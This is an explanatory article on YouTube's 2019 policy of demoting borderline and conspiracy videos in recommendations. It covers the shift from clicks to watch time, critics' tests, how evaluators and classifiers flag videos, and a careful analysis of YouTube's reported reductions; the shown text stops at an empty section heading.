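# YouTube's January 2019 decision to recommend less "borderline content"

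## What did YouTube announce in January 2019, and why?

On 25 January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that come close to breaking its Community Guidelines, the rules on what people may upload, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. YouTube called the near-violations "borderline content" and has since used the term for both kinds. The change applied to the recommender, the software that suggests videos on the homepage and beside or after the video a person is watching. The videos stayed on the site. People often read the decision as an early case of a company tuning a recommender away from engagement, meaning the clicks, viewing time, likes and shares that a platform can count.

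In its blog post, YouTube gave three examples of borderline content: phony miracle cures for serious illnesses, claims that the earth is flat, and blatantly false accounts of historic events such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. It expected the change to affect "less than one percent of the content on YouTube", but didn't say how many videos that was or what share of viewing they accounted for. YouTube would start with a very small set of videos in the United States and expand to more countries as the software that identifies such videos became more accurate. The software learns from the ratings of human evaluators. People could still find the videos through search, and subscribers to a channel could still get its videos as recommendations. YouTube would therefore demote these videos, meaning it would rank them lower in recommendations or leave them out, but keep them online.

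YouTube presented this as the latest in a series of changes to its recommendations. Some years earlier, it had acted against clickbait, meaning videos with misleading titles. More recently, it had acted against repetitive recommendations, such as one cookie video after another for a viewer who had watched a single snickerdoodle recipe.

YouTube promised to "begin reducing" recommendations of borderline content, but many headlines described this as a promise to end them. *YouTube demotes flat-earthers, conspiracy theorists* (2019), from the news agency AFP, reported that YouTube "will stop recommending" such videos, and Rosenblatt's NBC News story, *YouTube announces it will no longer recommend conspiracy videos*, reported the same. The Associated Press' *YouTube promises it will stop promoting conspiracy theory videos* had a similar headline, but its text said more carefully that YouTube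 would stop promoting "so many" of them. The Week's *YouTube says it'll try to stop recommending so many conspiracy theory videos* was among the few to point out that YouTube had spoken only of limiting such recommendations. The difference matters in practice because YouTube could still recommend a flat-earth video a year later without breaking the promise it had made.

### From clicks to watch time to surveys

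A recommender predicts what a person will do with a video. Cristos Goodrow, the engineer who ran YouTube's recommendations, explained in a 2021 post for YouTube that the system records what a person watches, finds other people with similar habits, and offers the first person what those others also watched. A tennis fan may get jazz videos, for example, because many fans of the same tennis videos like jazz. Before YouTube began building this system in 2008, it ranked videos by popularity, and few people watched the videos ranked this way.

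Recommendations depend heavily on which behaviour engineers design the software to predict. When Goodrow took over search and recommendations in early 2011, the target was clicks. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), his team found that people were moving from video to video without finishing any. Someone looking for footage of a fight would click on a picture of a punch and get a man talking about the punch. The viewer would then try another video, and the system counted each click as a success even though the viewer hadn't found the footage.

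In March 2012, YouTube changed how it chose which videos to recommend. Clicks would still count, but watch time, the total time people spend watching, would count for more. *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012), YouTube's notice to video makers, compared counting clicks to recommending a television show because many viewers had briefly flipped past it. Daily views immediately fell by about 20%. Goodrow recalled calls from video makers who had seen their views drop sharply and thought that something on the site was broken. One man, who had quit his job to make what Goodrow considered misleading videos, told him that he would no longer be able to pay his mortgage. However, the number of visitors held steady and watch time went up. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), a review of industry practice, cites Goodrow's 2021 post as evidence that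 retention also rose in the long term, meaning that more users kept coming back, but the post reports only the fall in views.

A 2016 paper by Google engineers describes how the later system handled watch time, and The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016) summarises the method, called weighted logistic regression. Suppose, as an invented example, that YouTube shows each of two videos to 100 people. Ten people click on the first, which has a misleading picture, and leave after half a minute. Four click on the second and stay for five minutes. A system that ranks by clicks puts the first video ahead. The weighted method counts each click as the number of minutes the person then watched, and each showing without a click as one. The first video now has 5 against 90, a ratio of about 0.06, and the second has 20 against 96, about 0.21, so the second ranks higher.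 These ratios are close to the average minutes watched per showing (0.05 and 0.20), which is what the engineers want to estimate.

Watch time was also a flawed measure, because people sometimes regret what they have watched, as Goodrow admitted of his own late nights on the site. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only the time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most people never fill in the survey, so another program predicts their answers, and YouTube checks its predictions against real answers held back from its training. Likes, dislikes and shares also feed into the ranking. In April 2018 a spokeswoman told MIT Technology Review (2018) that the system had "changed substantially" in five years and now used satisfaction as well as watch time. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, a paper by YouTube's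 engineers (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019), describes a ranking system with several competing objectives.

None of these targets measures whether a video is true. Goodrow acknowledged that a person may report being very satisfied with a video that claims the earth is flat, and that YouTube still does not want to recommend it. YouTube therefore had to judge borderline content by something other than viewers' own behaviour. It had made such judgements before 2019. By Goodrow's account, it had kept racy and violent videos out of recommendations since 2011 and had demoted sensational tabloid material in 2015, so the new step in 2019 was to apply the method to misinformation.

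### A billion hours a day and the feedback loop

*YouTube vs. Conspiracy Theorists*, a summary of reporting by Wired, describes YouTube changing its recommender to favour long watch times and plentiful comments to reach one billion hours of viewing a day. YouTube reached that goal in 2016, and Goodrow (2017), in *You know what's cool?*, credited the decision to value time over views. Business Insider explained that the longer people stay, the more advertisements YouTube can show them.

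Critics feared that such a system would reinforce its own predictions. When the recommender predicts that a video will hold attention, it shows the video to more people. Some of them watch it, their viewing becomes new evidence that the video holds attention, and the recommender shows it even more widely. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci suggested that the recommendations also change viewers' tastes. In a March 2018 New York Times article, quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review, she compared YouTube to a restaurant that keeps serving sugary, fatty food until its customers' tastes adjust and they ask for more, and whose managers then say they are only serving what people want.

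*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), a theoretical paper, separates two parts of this worry. It uses "echo chamber" for the way repeated exposure strengthens or weakens a user's interest, and "filter bubble" for the limited selection a recommender shows. The paper derives conditions under which the process becomes degenerate over time, but notes that experiments on real systems had given conflicting results.

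The loop promotes whichever videos hold people's attention longest, whether they are chess lessons or conspiracy theories. It favours conspiracy videos only if they hold attention better than the alternatives, at least among the people whose viewing dominates the data. Much of the dispute between YouTube and its critics was about whether they do.

### The pressure before the announcement

The most persistent critic was Guillaume Chaslot, a programmer who had worked on YouTube's recommender. He wrote in WIRED's *The Toxic Potential of YouTube’s Feedback Loop* that he worked on it from 2010 to 2011, and that one of his main tasks was to increase the time people spent on the site. While there, he built a prototype whose recommendations became more varied further down the page. Someone who searched for a Ford Focus would start to see cars in general, then other interests from their past searches.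 Chaslot left Google in 2013 and maintains that the company fired him for trying to give users more control over recommendations. He told KQED that a manager had advised him against the project shortly before he left. Google and YouTube did not address his account of the firing when MIT Technology Review asked.

In 2016 Chaslot began testing the recommender from outside. His software searched for a phrase, opened a video and then repeatedly followed the top "Up next" suggestion. He published the results on a website, AlgoTransparency, and Responsible Intelligent Systems (2017), a research project's site at Utrecht University, relayed some of the figures. After a search on whether the earth was flat or round, 90% of the recommended videos argued for a flat earth; after a video on the climate, 70% of the recommendations called climate change a hoax. These figures describe only the paths that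 lead from phrases Chaslot had picked, and a typical viewer does not always take the first suggestion. Chaslot acknowledged that outsiders could not tell how much recommendations had contributed to a video's views. One video about the Parkland school shooting had 2.5 million views, which might have taken 50 million recommendations, or 500,000 recommendations and a great deal of sharing. YouTube did not publish the number of recommendations.

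The Guardian based a February 2018 investigation on his data. It examined 8,000 videos that his software had collected between August and November 2016, half after searches for "Clinton" and half after searches for "Trump". The recommendations leaned against Hillary Clinton by about six to one for both searches and included dozens of clips with invented stories about her health and supposed crimes. Google strongly disagreed with the research, though a YouTube spokesperson told the paper there was "more to do here".

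More criticism followed within weeks. Tufekci reported that whatever political topic she started from, YouTube nudged her towards more extreme versions of it. Morris (2018) rightly called this exercise unscientific in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*. The Wall Street Journal found that recommendations often led to conspiracy theories and partisan channels even when users had shown no interest in them. In December 2018 members of Congress questioned Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about conspiracy theories on YouTube.

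BuzzFeed News published its own test of YouTube's recommendations on 24 January 2019, the day before the announcement. Its reporters ran 147 searches on 50 news and politics terms, each in a fresh session with no viewing history, and followed the top recommendation each time, for a total of 2,221 videos. One path went from a PBS clip about Congress to a video from an anti-immigration think tank in nine clicks. Another went in ten clicks from a BBC report on a speech by Nancy Pelosi to videos about QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret ring of powerful child abusers. But other paths ended in magic tricks, professional poker or a series about Dubai's airport, and the same search on the same day could give quite different results. BuzzFeed News found little overt ideological bias and called the recommender "an engagement monster". It did not report what share of the 2,221 videos were conspiratorial,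 so its examples show that such paths existed but not how common they were. YouTube replied that none of the videos in the article broke its rules and that it was still working on its recommendations for news and science.

YouTube named none of these critics in its announcement. The BuzzFeed article is very unlikely to have prompted the change, which depended on evaluators and software that YouTube could not have assembled overnight. But two years of similar reports, followed by questions from lawmakers, could plausibly have influenced the decision.

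YouTube never accepted its critics' main premise, that extreme content increased engagement. In March 2019, two months after the announcement, its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the New York Times that such content did not produce more engagement or watch time than other content. TheWrap reported that he also said this watch time brought in little money, because many advertisers avoid such videos, and called the idea that YouTube deliberately promoted them "purely a myth". Gizmodo found the claim about engagement strange, since Facebook had reported sharp rises in engagement for posts that came close to breaking its own rules. Mohan published no data with his claim, which could also be true on average even if the critics were right about a minority of viewers. Such videos may bore most people but keep a few watching for hours every day.

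### Chaslot's thread of 9 February 2019

Two weeks after the announcement, Chaslot posted a Twitter thread about one such person. HuffPost's *Man Praises YouTube's Crackdown On Conspiracy Videos He Once Promoted* reproduces the opening tweet, in which he wrote that he had worked on the AI that promoted these videos "by the *billions*". He called the change "a historic victory".

Chaslot then told the story of "Brian", an in-law of his best friend. Brian became depressed after his father died in a motorcycle accident, and he began watching conspiracy videos about the flat earth and aliens. By Chaslot's account, Brian now trusted nobody and no longer worked, saw friends or wanted children. Chaslot wrote that such a man was a "jackpot" for the recommender, a word that Tyson (2019) highlights in *YouTube video promotion AI change is a "historic victory"*. Chaslot and his colleagues had designed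 the system to increase the time people spent online, because more time meant more advertisements, so it treated Brian's viewing as a pattern to reproduce in others.

Paste's *YouTube Is Finally Regulating the Conspiratorial Garbage Their Platform Is Famous For* collects tweets in which Chaslot described how video makers become part of the loop. People who spend their lives on YouTube influence recommendations more than others do. (Someone who watches for ten hours a day adds twenty times as much watch time as someone who watches for half an hour.) The videos they watch therefore get more views, video makers notice and produce more like them, and people spend still more time watching them. Chaslot compared this with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to produce racist messages within a day of its release. As an example from YouTube, he said the recommender had promoted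 flat-earth videos about ten times as much as round-earth ones, which roughly fits the 90% he had measured two years earlier. He also mentioned a Seattle man who had killed his brother because he believed his brother was a lizard, and whose public list of liked videos gave some idea of what he had been watching.

According to Packt Hub's summary, Chaslot argued that YouTube could have responded to the problem by getting people to spend more time on round-earth videos, but chose the harder option of changing its AI. He expected the change to have a huge effect because the channels concerned had billions of views, the vast majority from recommendations. One channel, secureteam10, had half a billion views.

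Chaslot even put a number on the people it would spare. If the change removed between 1 billion and 10 billion views, and if one person "falls" for every 100,000 views, then:

- 1,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 10,000 people
- 10,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 100,000 people

The division is correct, but the rate of one in 100,000 is his assumption, as he acknowledged, and no measurement supports it. At one in a million, the same views would give 1,000 to 10,000 people, and at one in 10,000, 100,000 to a million. He also guessed the range of views, which equals the total views of two to twenty channels the size of secureteam10, and he didn't specify a period over which the views would disappear. YouTube later reported the effect as a percentage fall in watch time, which can't be converted into a number of views. A fixed rate per view is also hard to reconcile with Brian's case. If a few people watch thousands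 of these videos each, a billion views may involve far fewer people than the calculation suggests.

Chaslot's testimony is strongest on what YouTube's engineers were trying to achieve in 2010 and 2011. He left the recommendation team before watch time became the main target in 2012 and before surveys entered the ranking, and his knowledge of the 2019 system came from outside tests. Nobody can tell from the histories of Brian and the man in Seattle which effects came from the recommender and which came from grief or illness.

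### The free-speech objection

A reader commenting on Tyson's article objected to the change, asking who would decide which videos were false and what right they had to do so. The reader argued that people had once believed the earth was flat. Although the reader accepted the examples YouTube had given, they predicted that the method would be extended to people with the "wrong" political opinions, and that makers of unconventional videos would give up once nobody saw their work.

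YouTube's announcement had already answered the charge that it was deleting lawful opinions. The change affected only recommendations, "not whether a video is available on YouTube", and in the company's view this struck a balance between free speech and its responsibility to users. This is much less reassuring for video makers who worry about being seen, because recommendations bring YouTube more viewing than subscriptions or searches do, as Goodrow confirmed in a 2021 post for YouTube. If Chaslot was right about where the affected channels got their views, they could lose most of their audience through demotion even if YouTube removed none of their videos.

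But a recommender has to put something first, and somebody at YouTube also chose to rank by watch time. In the Paste article, Jacob Weindling took the announcement as an overdue admission that YouTube was an editorial company. Goodrow later said YouTube did not delete borderline videos because misinformation changes quickly and often lacks a clear consensus on what counts, unlike terrorism or child safety. The reader who commented on Tyson's article could have made the same argument against demoting the videos.

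## How does YouTube find and demote these videos, and does it lose engagement?

YouTube at first denied that it decided which videos were borderline. About a week after the announcement, a spokesperson told Gizmodo, "We don't determine what is borderline under our policies." The company relied instead on "everyday people across the US" and on experts, whose judgements would train the software. It wouldn't say who they were or which organisations they belonged to. The denial is misleading because, although outsiders rate the videos, YouTube defined the category, chose the guidelines that the raters follow, and decides what happens to a video they rate badly.

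### From ratings to rankings

The evaluators use Google's public manual for people who judge its search results. It is more than 160 pages long and includes a definition of web pages that could misinform or deceive users. YouTube refused to tell Gizmodo on the record how much of the manual applied to videos. *Do Not Recommend?* (Gillespie, 2022), a study of how platforms limit the reach of posts without deleting them, reports that thousands of independent workers do the rating as piecework. YouTube says the workers get extra time for each video and may search the web before they answer.

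Goodrow wrote in his 2021 post for YouTube that evaluators assess whether a video is inaccurate, misleading or deceptive, whether it is insensitive or intolerant, and whether it could cause harm. Each video sent out for rating gets up to nine opinions, according to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, a December 2019 progress report. Doctors advise on videos about particular medical treatments. YouTube combines the answers into a score for how likely the video is to be borderline or to contain harmful misinformation. It says it uses the evaluators' "consensus", but it hasn't explained what it does when they split five to four.

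The ratings then train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to estimate whether a new video is borderline. In late 2019 YouTube was running its models on hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day, far more than the evaluators could watch, so most demotions must rest on the software's prediction rather than a person's judgment of the video. YouTube built a separate classifier for borderline content. According to Gillespie, Facebook seems to reuse the classifiers that find posts to delete, and demotes posts that score just short of deletion. That would work poorly for a flat-earth lecture, which may be entirely false without coming close to breaking the rules on violence or hate.

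It was unclear whether the software of the time could reliably identify these videos. In *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019), Reza Zadeh, whose company Matroid sells video-analysis software, said such programs could find every video about the moon landing but struggled to tell whether a video questioned it. He said they were good at nouns but bad at verbs and adjectives. A classifier with this weakness would demote some videos that debunk a conspiracy theory along with those that promote it. YouTube replied that people reviewed these nuances but declined to say how many reviewers it had.

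YouTube can limit how often it recommends a video at two points. Its recommender first gathers a few hundred candidates for each viewer from the whole site, then ranks them. A video left out of the candidates is never recommended to that viewer, while one that is only ranked lower can still reach a viewer whose history matches it closely. Gillespie notes that a platform can also do either for only some viewers. YouTube has not said which method it uses for borderline videos, but its exception for subscribers means that the treatment depends at least partly on who is watching. Its earlier measures included both methods. It left out racy and violent videos and, from 2016, videos likely to show children in risky situations, but it described its treatment of tabloid material as demotion.

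Suppose, as an invented example, that eight of nine evaluators have rated a flat-earth lecture inaccurate and misleading, and that YouTube has trained its classifier on this lecture and thousands of other rated videos. A man then uploads his own video, *The Horizon Never Curves*. No evaluator ever sees it, but it resembles the lecture, and the classifier gives it a 92% chance of being borderline, above the example's threshold of 80%. For a viewer who likes space documentaries, the recommender had predicted six minutes of viewing for the man's video, five for a film about Saturn and four for a telescope review. A three-minute penalty moves his video from first place to last, and he can see only that fewer people are watching. His subscribers may still get it as a recommendation, and anyone can find it by searching for the title.

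The film about Saturn may also get a boost, because YouTube separately scores how "authoritative" a video is. Evaluators consider whether the video delivers what it promises, what expertise its subject requires, the reputation of the speaker and the channel, and whether the video is satire. The higher the score, the more YouTube promotes the video when people look for news and information. YouTube began to favour authoritative sources in 2017, both in search results and in watch-next, the part of the recommender that suggests what to play after the current video. In December 2019 it reported that on average 93% of the top ten search results for newsworthy events came from high-authority channels. An amateur's accurate video about telescopes might score too low on authority to get the boost, but YouTube wouldn't demote it as borderline content.

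### Secrecy and accountability

YouTube has not published the threshold for demoting a video, the size of the penalty or a list of demoted videos. In its descriptions of the process from 2019 to 2021, YouTube did not mention notifying a video's maker or offering a way to appeal.

Gillespie argues that demotion is content moderation, the policing of what people post, and that platforms have largely escaped the scrutiny that comes with it. YouTube announced its policy under the title "Continuing our work to improve recommendations", which treated misinformation, like clickbait, as a matter of customer satisfaction. People can see when a platform has deleted a video, but a demoted video stays up with a smaller audience, and its maker can't tell whether the cause was demotion, a dull title or a busy news day. When Gillespie wrote, many platforms published transparency reports on deletions, but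 they did not report demotions. Creators who suspected that a platform was hiding their work had to gather the evidence themselves, and some of the best evidence about demotion came from surveys of these creators.

Gillespie also doubts that platforms could easily be transparent about demotion. A video's audience tomorrow depends on who happens to see it today, so nobody can say how many views a demoted video would otherwise have had. This is a good reason not to expect a count of lost views for each video, but it doesn't explain why a platform couldn't tell a creator that its classifier had labelled a video borderline, which requires no such estimate. Despite his criticisms, he thinks demotion may be the most mature step platforms have taken in moderation, because public debate may need someone to curate it.

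In one British case, the public learned who was affected. In April 2019 YouTube treated the videos of Tommy Robinson, a far-right activist, as borderline, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Expands New “Borderline Content”-Hunting Algorithm To The U.K* (2019). YouTube removed them from search results and barred him from livestreaming. Both measures went beyond the January policy, which had promised to leave search alone, so YouTube did not always apply the same penalty to videos it considered borderline.

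Goodrow cited the lack of a clear consensus as one reason for not deleting such videos. Another was that what counts as misinformation can vary with a person's perspective and background. Employees at several platforms gave Gillespie a more self-interested reason, that demotion provokes fewer accusations of censorship, especially from conservatives. He adds that a platform can keep earning money from people who seek the videos out. He interviewed a dozen or more employees at five companies and agreed to keep the conversations as background, so readers can't tell whether anyone at YouTube gave the reason about censorship. The point about money is weaker for YouTube than for some other platforms if, as Goodrow says, advertisers avoid these videos.

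### Did YouTube give up engagement?

The main evidence for reading the policy as a move away from engagement is Goodrow's post, in which he wrote that clicks, watch time, survey answers, shares and likes "can be overruled" by YouTube's responsibility to its users and to society.

Some real viewers resemble the satisfied flat-earth viewer in Goodrow's example. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford, told Bergen and Shaw that loyal viewers of extremist channels generally like what they watch. On the five latest videos from Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, likes outnumbered dislikes by more than 30 to one. A recommender that relied on satisfaction would have kept recommending such videos to the people who enjoyed them.

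But YouTube can overrule engagement in particular cases without losing much of it overall. Goodrow wrote that YouTube had seen no evidence that borderline content was more engaging on average than other content. His example was that people upload far more videos saying the earth is flat than saying it is round, but the flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average. This comparison is weak evidence, for three reasons:

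- Goodrow published it more than two years after YouTube began demoting flat-earth videos, and demotion itself reduces views.
- A low average can go with a large total. If 1,000 flat-earth videos get 2,000 views each and 100 round-earth videos get 10,000 each, the flat-earth videos have twice as many views in all.
- A recommender compares how people respond when it shows them a video, and views per upload don't measure that.

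Mohan had made the same claim in March 2019. A month later, a YouTube spokesperson told Bloomberg that extreme content generally "does not perform well on the platform", according to Gizmodo's *YouTube Says ‘Extreme’ Videos Don’t Do Well*. The spokesperson was responding to accusations that executives had ignored employees' warnings about toxic videos in pursuit of engagement.

Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reported the opposite pattern. He wrote in November 2018 that posts close to breaking the rules drew more engagement on average, even when people said afterwards that they didn't like them. Zuckerberg illustrated this with curves that look mathematical but are not, as Gillespie points out. Both companies may be right, because comments and shares count for a lot on Facebook and an outrageous post can attract them in seconds, whereas YouTube's watch time requires people to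 keep watching.

Staff from several other platforms gave accounts closer to Zuckerberg's. At the workshop behind *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, many participants reported that low-quality items tended to attract more engagement, especially in politics and health. The same review warns against measuring the link between quality and engagement only on items a platform has chosen to show, if quality already affects that choice. Goodrow's flat-earth comparison has this problem.

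### The 0.5% rise in watch time

Goodrow gives only one experimental result, and it concerns "salacious or tabloid-type content" such as celebrity gossip, which YouTube began demoting in 2015. Watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months when YouTube demoted this content, compared with placing no limits on it. YouTube has published no such comparison for the 2019 change.

The tabloid test still suggests that the effect on watch time depends on when it is measured. The workshop review cites Goodrow's earlier account, in a book by John Doerr, that watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but by three months had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Feature launch experiments typically run for one or two weeks, so a team that judged the tabloid demotion on watch time at that point might well have dropped it. Facebook saw a similar reversal when it gave a random group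 of users a feed with fewer penalties for low-quality posts. After a month these users were more active than others, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active.

Borderline videos may or may not follow the same pattern. A person who regrets an evening of celebrity gossip may come back more often once the gossip is gone, but a committed flat-earther may leave. Either way, the effect on watch time is probably small. YouTube said in December 2019 that borderline content made up a fraction of 1% of what people in the United States watched, less than meditation videos. The share may have been higher before the demotion. If it had been 2%, and demotion had removed half of it without people watching anything else instead, YouTube would have lost 1% of its American watch time.

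The loss of revenue would be smaller still, because both YouTube's own rules and advertisers' reluctance keep advertisements off many borderline videos. Goodrow therefore described each view of a borderline video as a lost opportunity to make money. That is true if the viewer would otherwise have watched a video with advertisements, but not if they would have closed the site. He also wrote that such videos create distrust among advertisers, the press and policymakers, and concluded that "Responsibility is good for business." If he is right, the policy served YouTube's long-term commercial interest.

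### A filter or a new objective?

It helps to separate two things that people can mean by tuning a recommender away from engagement. A company can change the objective, meaning the quantity by which the recommender ranks every video, as YouTube did when it moved from clicks to watch time. Or it can keep the objective and add a filter that catches a small class of videos. In a simplified form, which is not YouTube's own, let V be the recommender's prediction of how much a viewer will watch and enjoy a video, B the classifier's borderline score, T the threshold and P the penalty. With the filter:

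- if B is at or below T, the ranking score is V;
- if B is above T, the ranking score is V − P.

The score is still V for chess lessons, music and nearly everything else, so the recommender still ranks these videos by engagement and satisfaction. A new objective would replace V itself. An undated YouTube fact sheet is consistent with a filter, since it describes the reduction of borderline content as a "responsibility signal", separate from the measures of clicks, viewing time and satisfaction.

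YouTube was working on a new objective at about the same time. Bergen and Shaw reported in April 2019 that it had introduced an internal measure called "quality watch time", meant to identify videos that did more than hold people's attention. The measure affected search results, advertising and payments to creators as well as recommendations. It would have been a much larger change than demoting flat-earth videos, and a riskier one, because YouTube earns most when many people watch for a long time. But YouTube had not yet decided how to define quality. It declined to comment on the measure and didn't say whether it had given up watch time as a goal.

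The borderline policy did add a company-wide goal unrelated to engagement: YouTube aims to keep views of these videos from recommendations below 0.5%. The workshop review distinguishes such targets from the quantities in a ranking formula. YouTube also said it had made more than 30 changes in 2019 to reduce these recommendations, and a single filter may not describe them all. But the public evidence suggests that the recommender still ranks by engagement and satisfaction, with an exception for a small class of videos.

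Researchers have treated exceptions like this as attempts to align recommenders with human values. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) take this idea from AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system act on the values of those it serves. They don't discuss YouTube's 2019 decision, but it closely matches the pattern they found at companies such as Facebook and Twitter. Designers identify an unwanted kind of content, such as clickbait, and find a way to measure it, usually with a classifier trained on human labels. Then they adjust the recommender by adding the measure to its training, favouring new features that improve the measure, or removing and re-ranking items just before people see them. YouTube's account of demotion best fits the last method.

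The same paper criticises this approach as reactive. Companies deal with problems one at a time, often after they have become widespread, and mainly with those their own designers notice. The designers' moral views therefore carry more weight than other people's, and users seldom have a say. YouTube acted after two years of public criticism, and its outside raters applied a category the company had already chosen. The decision also shows why it is hard to call such a system aligned. Stray and colleagues want recommendations to serve users, designers and society as a whole, but a flat-earther who is happy with their recommendations wants something different from the wider public, and YouTube sided with the public.

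### The rollout and the policy since 2021

YouTube confirmed in August 2019 that it would extend the change from the United States to Britain. By December it had added Ireland, South Africa and other English-speaking countries, and had begun in Brazil, France, Germany, Mexico and Spain. By March 2021 the policy covered every country where YouTube operates.

In June 2025, YouTube's page on harmful content still described the policy and the 0.5% goal. In January 2022, its separate *Recommendations* page explained how YouTube limited "borderline content", but by June 2026 the phrase was gone. YouTube instead said there that a channel's reputation and quality affect how, when and to whom it shows the channel's videos, and that external evaluators still help to judge quality. YouTube may have dropped the category, renamed it or merely shortened the page.

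YouTube's log of policy changes doesn't show whether the policy is still in force either. As of April 2026, its section on the Community Guidelines had no entry about demoting borderline videos. But it also had none for the policy's worldwide extension in 2021, so YouTube could probably have ended the policy without recording it there.

The log mostly covers what YouTube deletes or restricts by age, and these rules have loosened in some areas and tightened in others. In June 2023 YouTube stopped removing false claims that fraud had changed the result of the 2020 American presidential election (Love, 2023, *YouTube does an about-face on election denial videos*). Such videos could then stay on the site, but YouTube did not have to recommend them. Three months later YouTube began removing videos that promote unproven treatments as a guaranteed cure for cancer. In 2021 Goodrow had given a video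 claiming that orange juice can cure cancer as an example of one to demote, and YouTube might now delete it. A fall in recommendations of borderline videos could therefore come partly from changes in what YouTube deletes.

YouTube still uses demotion, whether or not it still uses the borderline label. On 1 October 2026, Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube updates Shorts algorithm to put more focus on original content*, reported that YouTube would "reduce the reach" of Shorts, its brief vertical videos, that people copy from other creators without adding anything of their own. The change targets copying rather than falsehood, and YouTube's stated aim is to give viewers a better experience and original creators a better chance to grow. As in 2019, some coverage exaggerated the change. The headline of Romero (2026), *YouTube says Shorts recommendations won't surface unoriginal content*, implies that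 these videos will not be recommended at all, but YouTube promised only to reduce their reach.

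## How far did recommendations of these videos fall?

YouTube says that by autumn 2019 it had achieved a 70% cut in the time Americans spent watching borderline videos it recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (*A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, 2020) tracked YouTube's recommendations from outside the company for 15 months. They found a similar fall in recommendations of conspiracy videos by June 2019, followed by a partial rebound.

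### YouTube's 50% and 70%

YouTube gave the first figure on 5 June 2019 in *Our ongoing work to tackle hate*, a post mainly about new hate speech rules. YouTube said that watch time from recommendations of borderline videos had dropped by "over 50%" in the United States. Google published nearly the same text on its Indian blog, but with "the number of views" in place of watch time. In *YouTube to Remove Thousands of Videos Pushing Extreme Views*, Roose and Conger (2019) cited a company spokesman who said recommendations had dropped by 50%.

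Recommendations, views and watch time can fall by different amounts. YouTube makes a recommendation whenever it shows someone a video, a view follows only if the person plays it, and watch time depends on how long they watch. If YouTube halves its recommendations of flat-earth videos but keeps showing them to the people most likely to click, views fall by less than half, and watch time falls by even less if those people also watch the longest. All three may have fallen by about half, but YouTube has never published the figures together.

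In December 2019 YouTube raised the figure to an average drop of 70% in watch time from non-subscribed recommendations in the United States. In a footnote, it said it had compared the 28 days from 17 September to 14 October with the time when it "first started taking action" in January, but it gave no exact dates for the January level. The starting point matters because recommendations of conspiracy videos had peaked at the end of 2018, by Faddoul and colleagues' count, so part of the drop may have happened anyway.

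When YouTube repeated the 70% figure, it described the drop more broadly. An undated YouTube fact sheet omits the word "borderline", so it literally reports a 70% drop in watch time on all non-subscribed recommendations, which is surely a mistake. In October 2021 Goodrow spoke of a 70% drop in "the watch time of this content", according to Business Today's *YouTube aims to reduce borderline content views from recommendations* (2021). Taken literally, that covers all viewing of borderline videos, however people found them.

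### What a 70% fall leaves out

YouTube published no absolute amounts, so nobody outside can tell how many hours the 70% represents. The figure also excludes viewing by subscribers and viewing that starts from a search or a link on another site. The following invented numbers, in thousands of hours a day, show how much this can matter:

| How people reached borderline videos | January | October |
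|---|---|---|
| Non-subscribed recommendations | 30 | 9 |
| Channels they subscribe to | 35 | 35 |
| Search | 20 | 20 |
| Links from other sites | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 79 |

Recommended viewing has fallen by 70%, but total viewing has fallen by only 21%. If people make up a third of the lost hours by searching for some of the videos YouTube no longer recommends to them, the fall in total viewing is 14%.

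The total would fall further if recommendations had supplied more of the original viewing. If 80 of the 100 came from non-subscribed recommendations, the total would drop to 44, a fall of 56%. But recommendations would then still supply more than half of what remained, whereas Goodrow wrote in a 2021 post for YouTube that borderline videos by then got most of their views from other sources. If he was right, the 70% still held and the other sources stayed level, total viewing fell by less than about 54%. This ceiling is rough because it combines American watch time from 2019 with views from 2021.

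YouTube also left unclear which videos it was counting. The spokesman declined to give Roose and Conger specific data on what it considered borderline, and YouTube said in its June post that it would soon reduce recommendations of more videos. If the October figure tracks the videos YouTube had identified in January, some of the fall is probably due to age, since most videos lose viewers as they get older. If it instead covers whatever the classifier labelled borderline in October, YouTube was comparing different sets of videos.

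Deletions also complicate the comparison. The June rules banned videos that deny the Holocaust or the Sandy Hook school shooting, and some of these had probably counted as borderline until then. A deleted video gets no more watch time, whether or not YouTube would have kept recommending it.

### 0.5% of what?

YouTube's later goal of 0.5% has a similar problem, because the company and the press have described it in several ways. Goodrow's post gives the goal as views of borderline content from recommendations "below 0.5% of overall views on YouTube". The fact sheet gives the goal as views of "non-subscribed, recommended borderline content below 0.5%", without specifying the total. In the Business Today report, Goodrow said that borderline content was less than 1% of all viewing and that YouTube wanted to get "this number", which would include views from search and subscriptions, below half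 a per cent. Tubefilter (2022) used another base, reporting Mohan's "significantly below 1%" as the share of borderline views that come from recommendations.

Suppose, as an invented example, that out of every million views on YouTube, 8,000 are of borderline videos and 2,000 of those come from recommendations. Then:

- recommended borderline views are 0.2% of all views, and YouTube meets the goal in Goodrow's post;
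- all borderline views are 0.8% of all views, and YouTube misses the goal as he put it to reporters;
- recommendations supply 25% of borderline views, fifty times the limit if the goal used Tubefilter's base.

Goodrow's written version is the most likely to be right, since it is the only one from YouTube that fully states what its percentage is a share of. Tubefilter's reading is hard to reconcile with his remark that "most" borderline views came from elsewhere, which would be an understatement for more than 99%. But the written version also sets an easy target. YouTube had said in December 2019 that all borderline content together was a fraction of 1% of American viewing, so the recommended part may already have been below 0.5% there. A share that small can still be a lot of viewing, since half a per cent of the billion hours people watched each day in 2016 is five million hours.

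### Counting recommendations from outside

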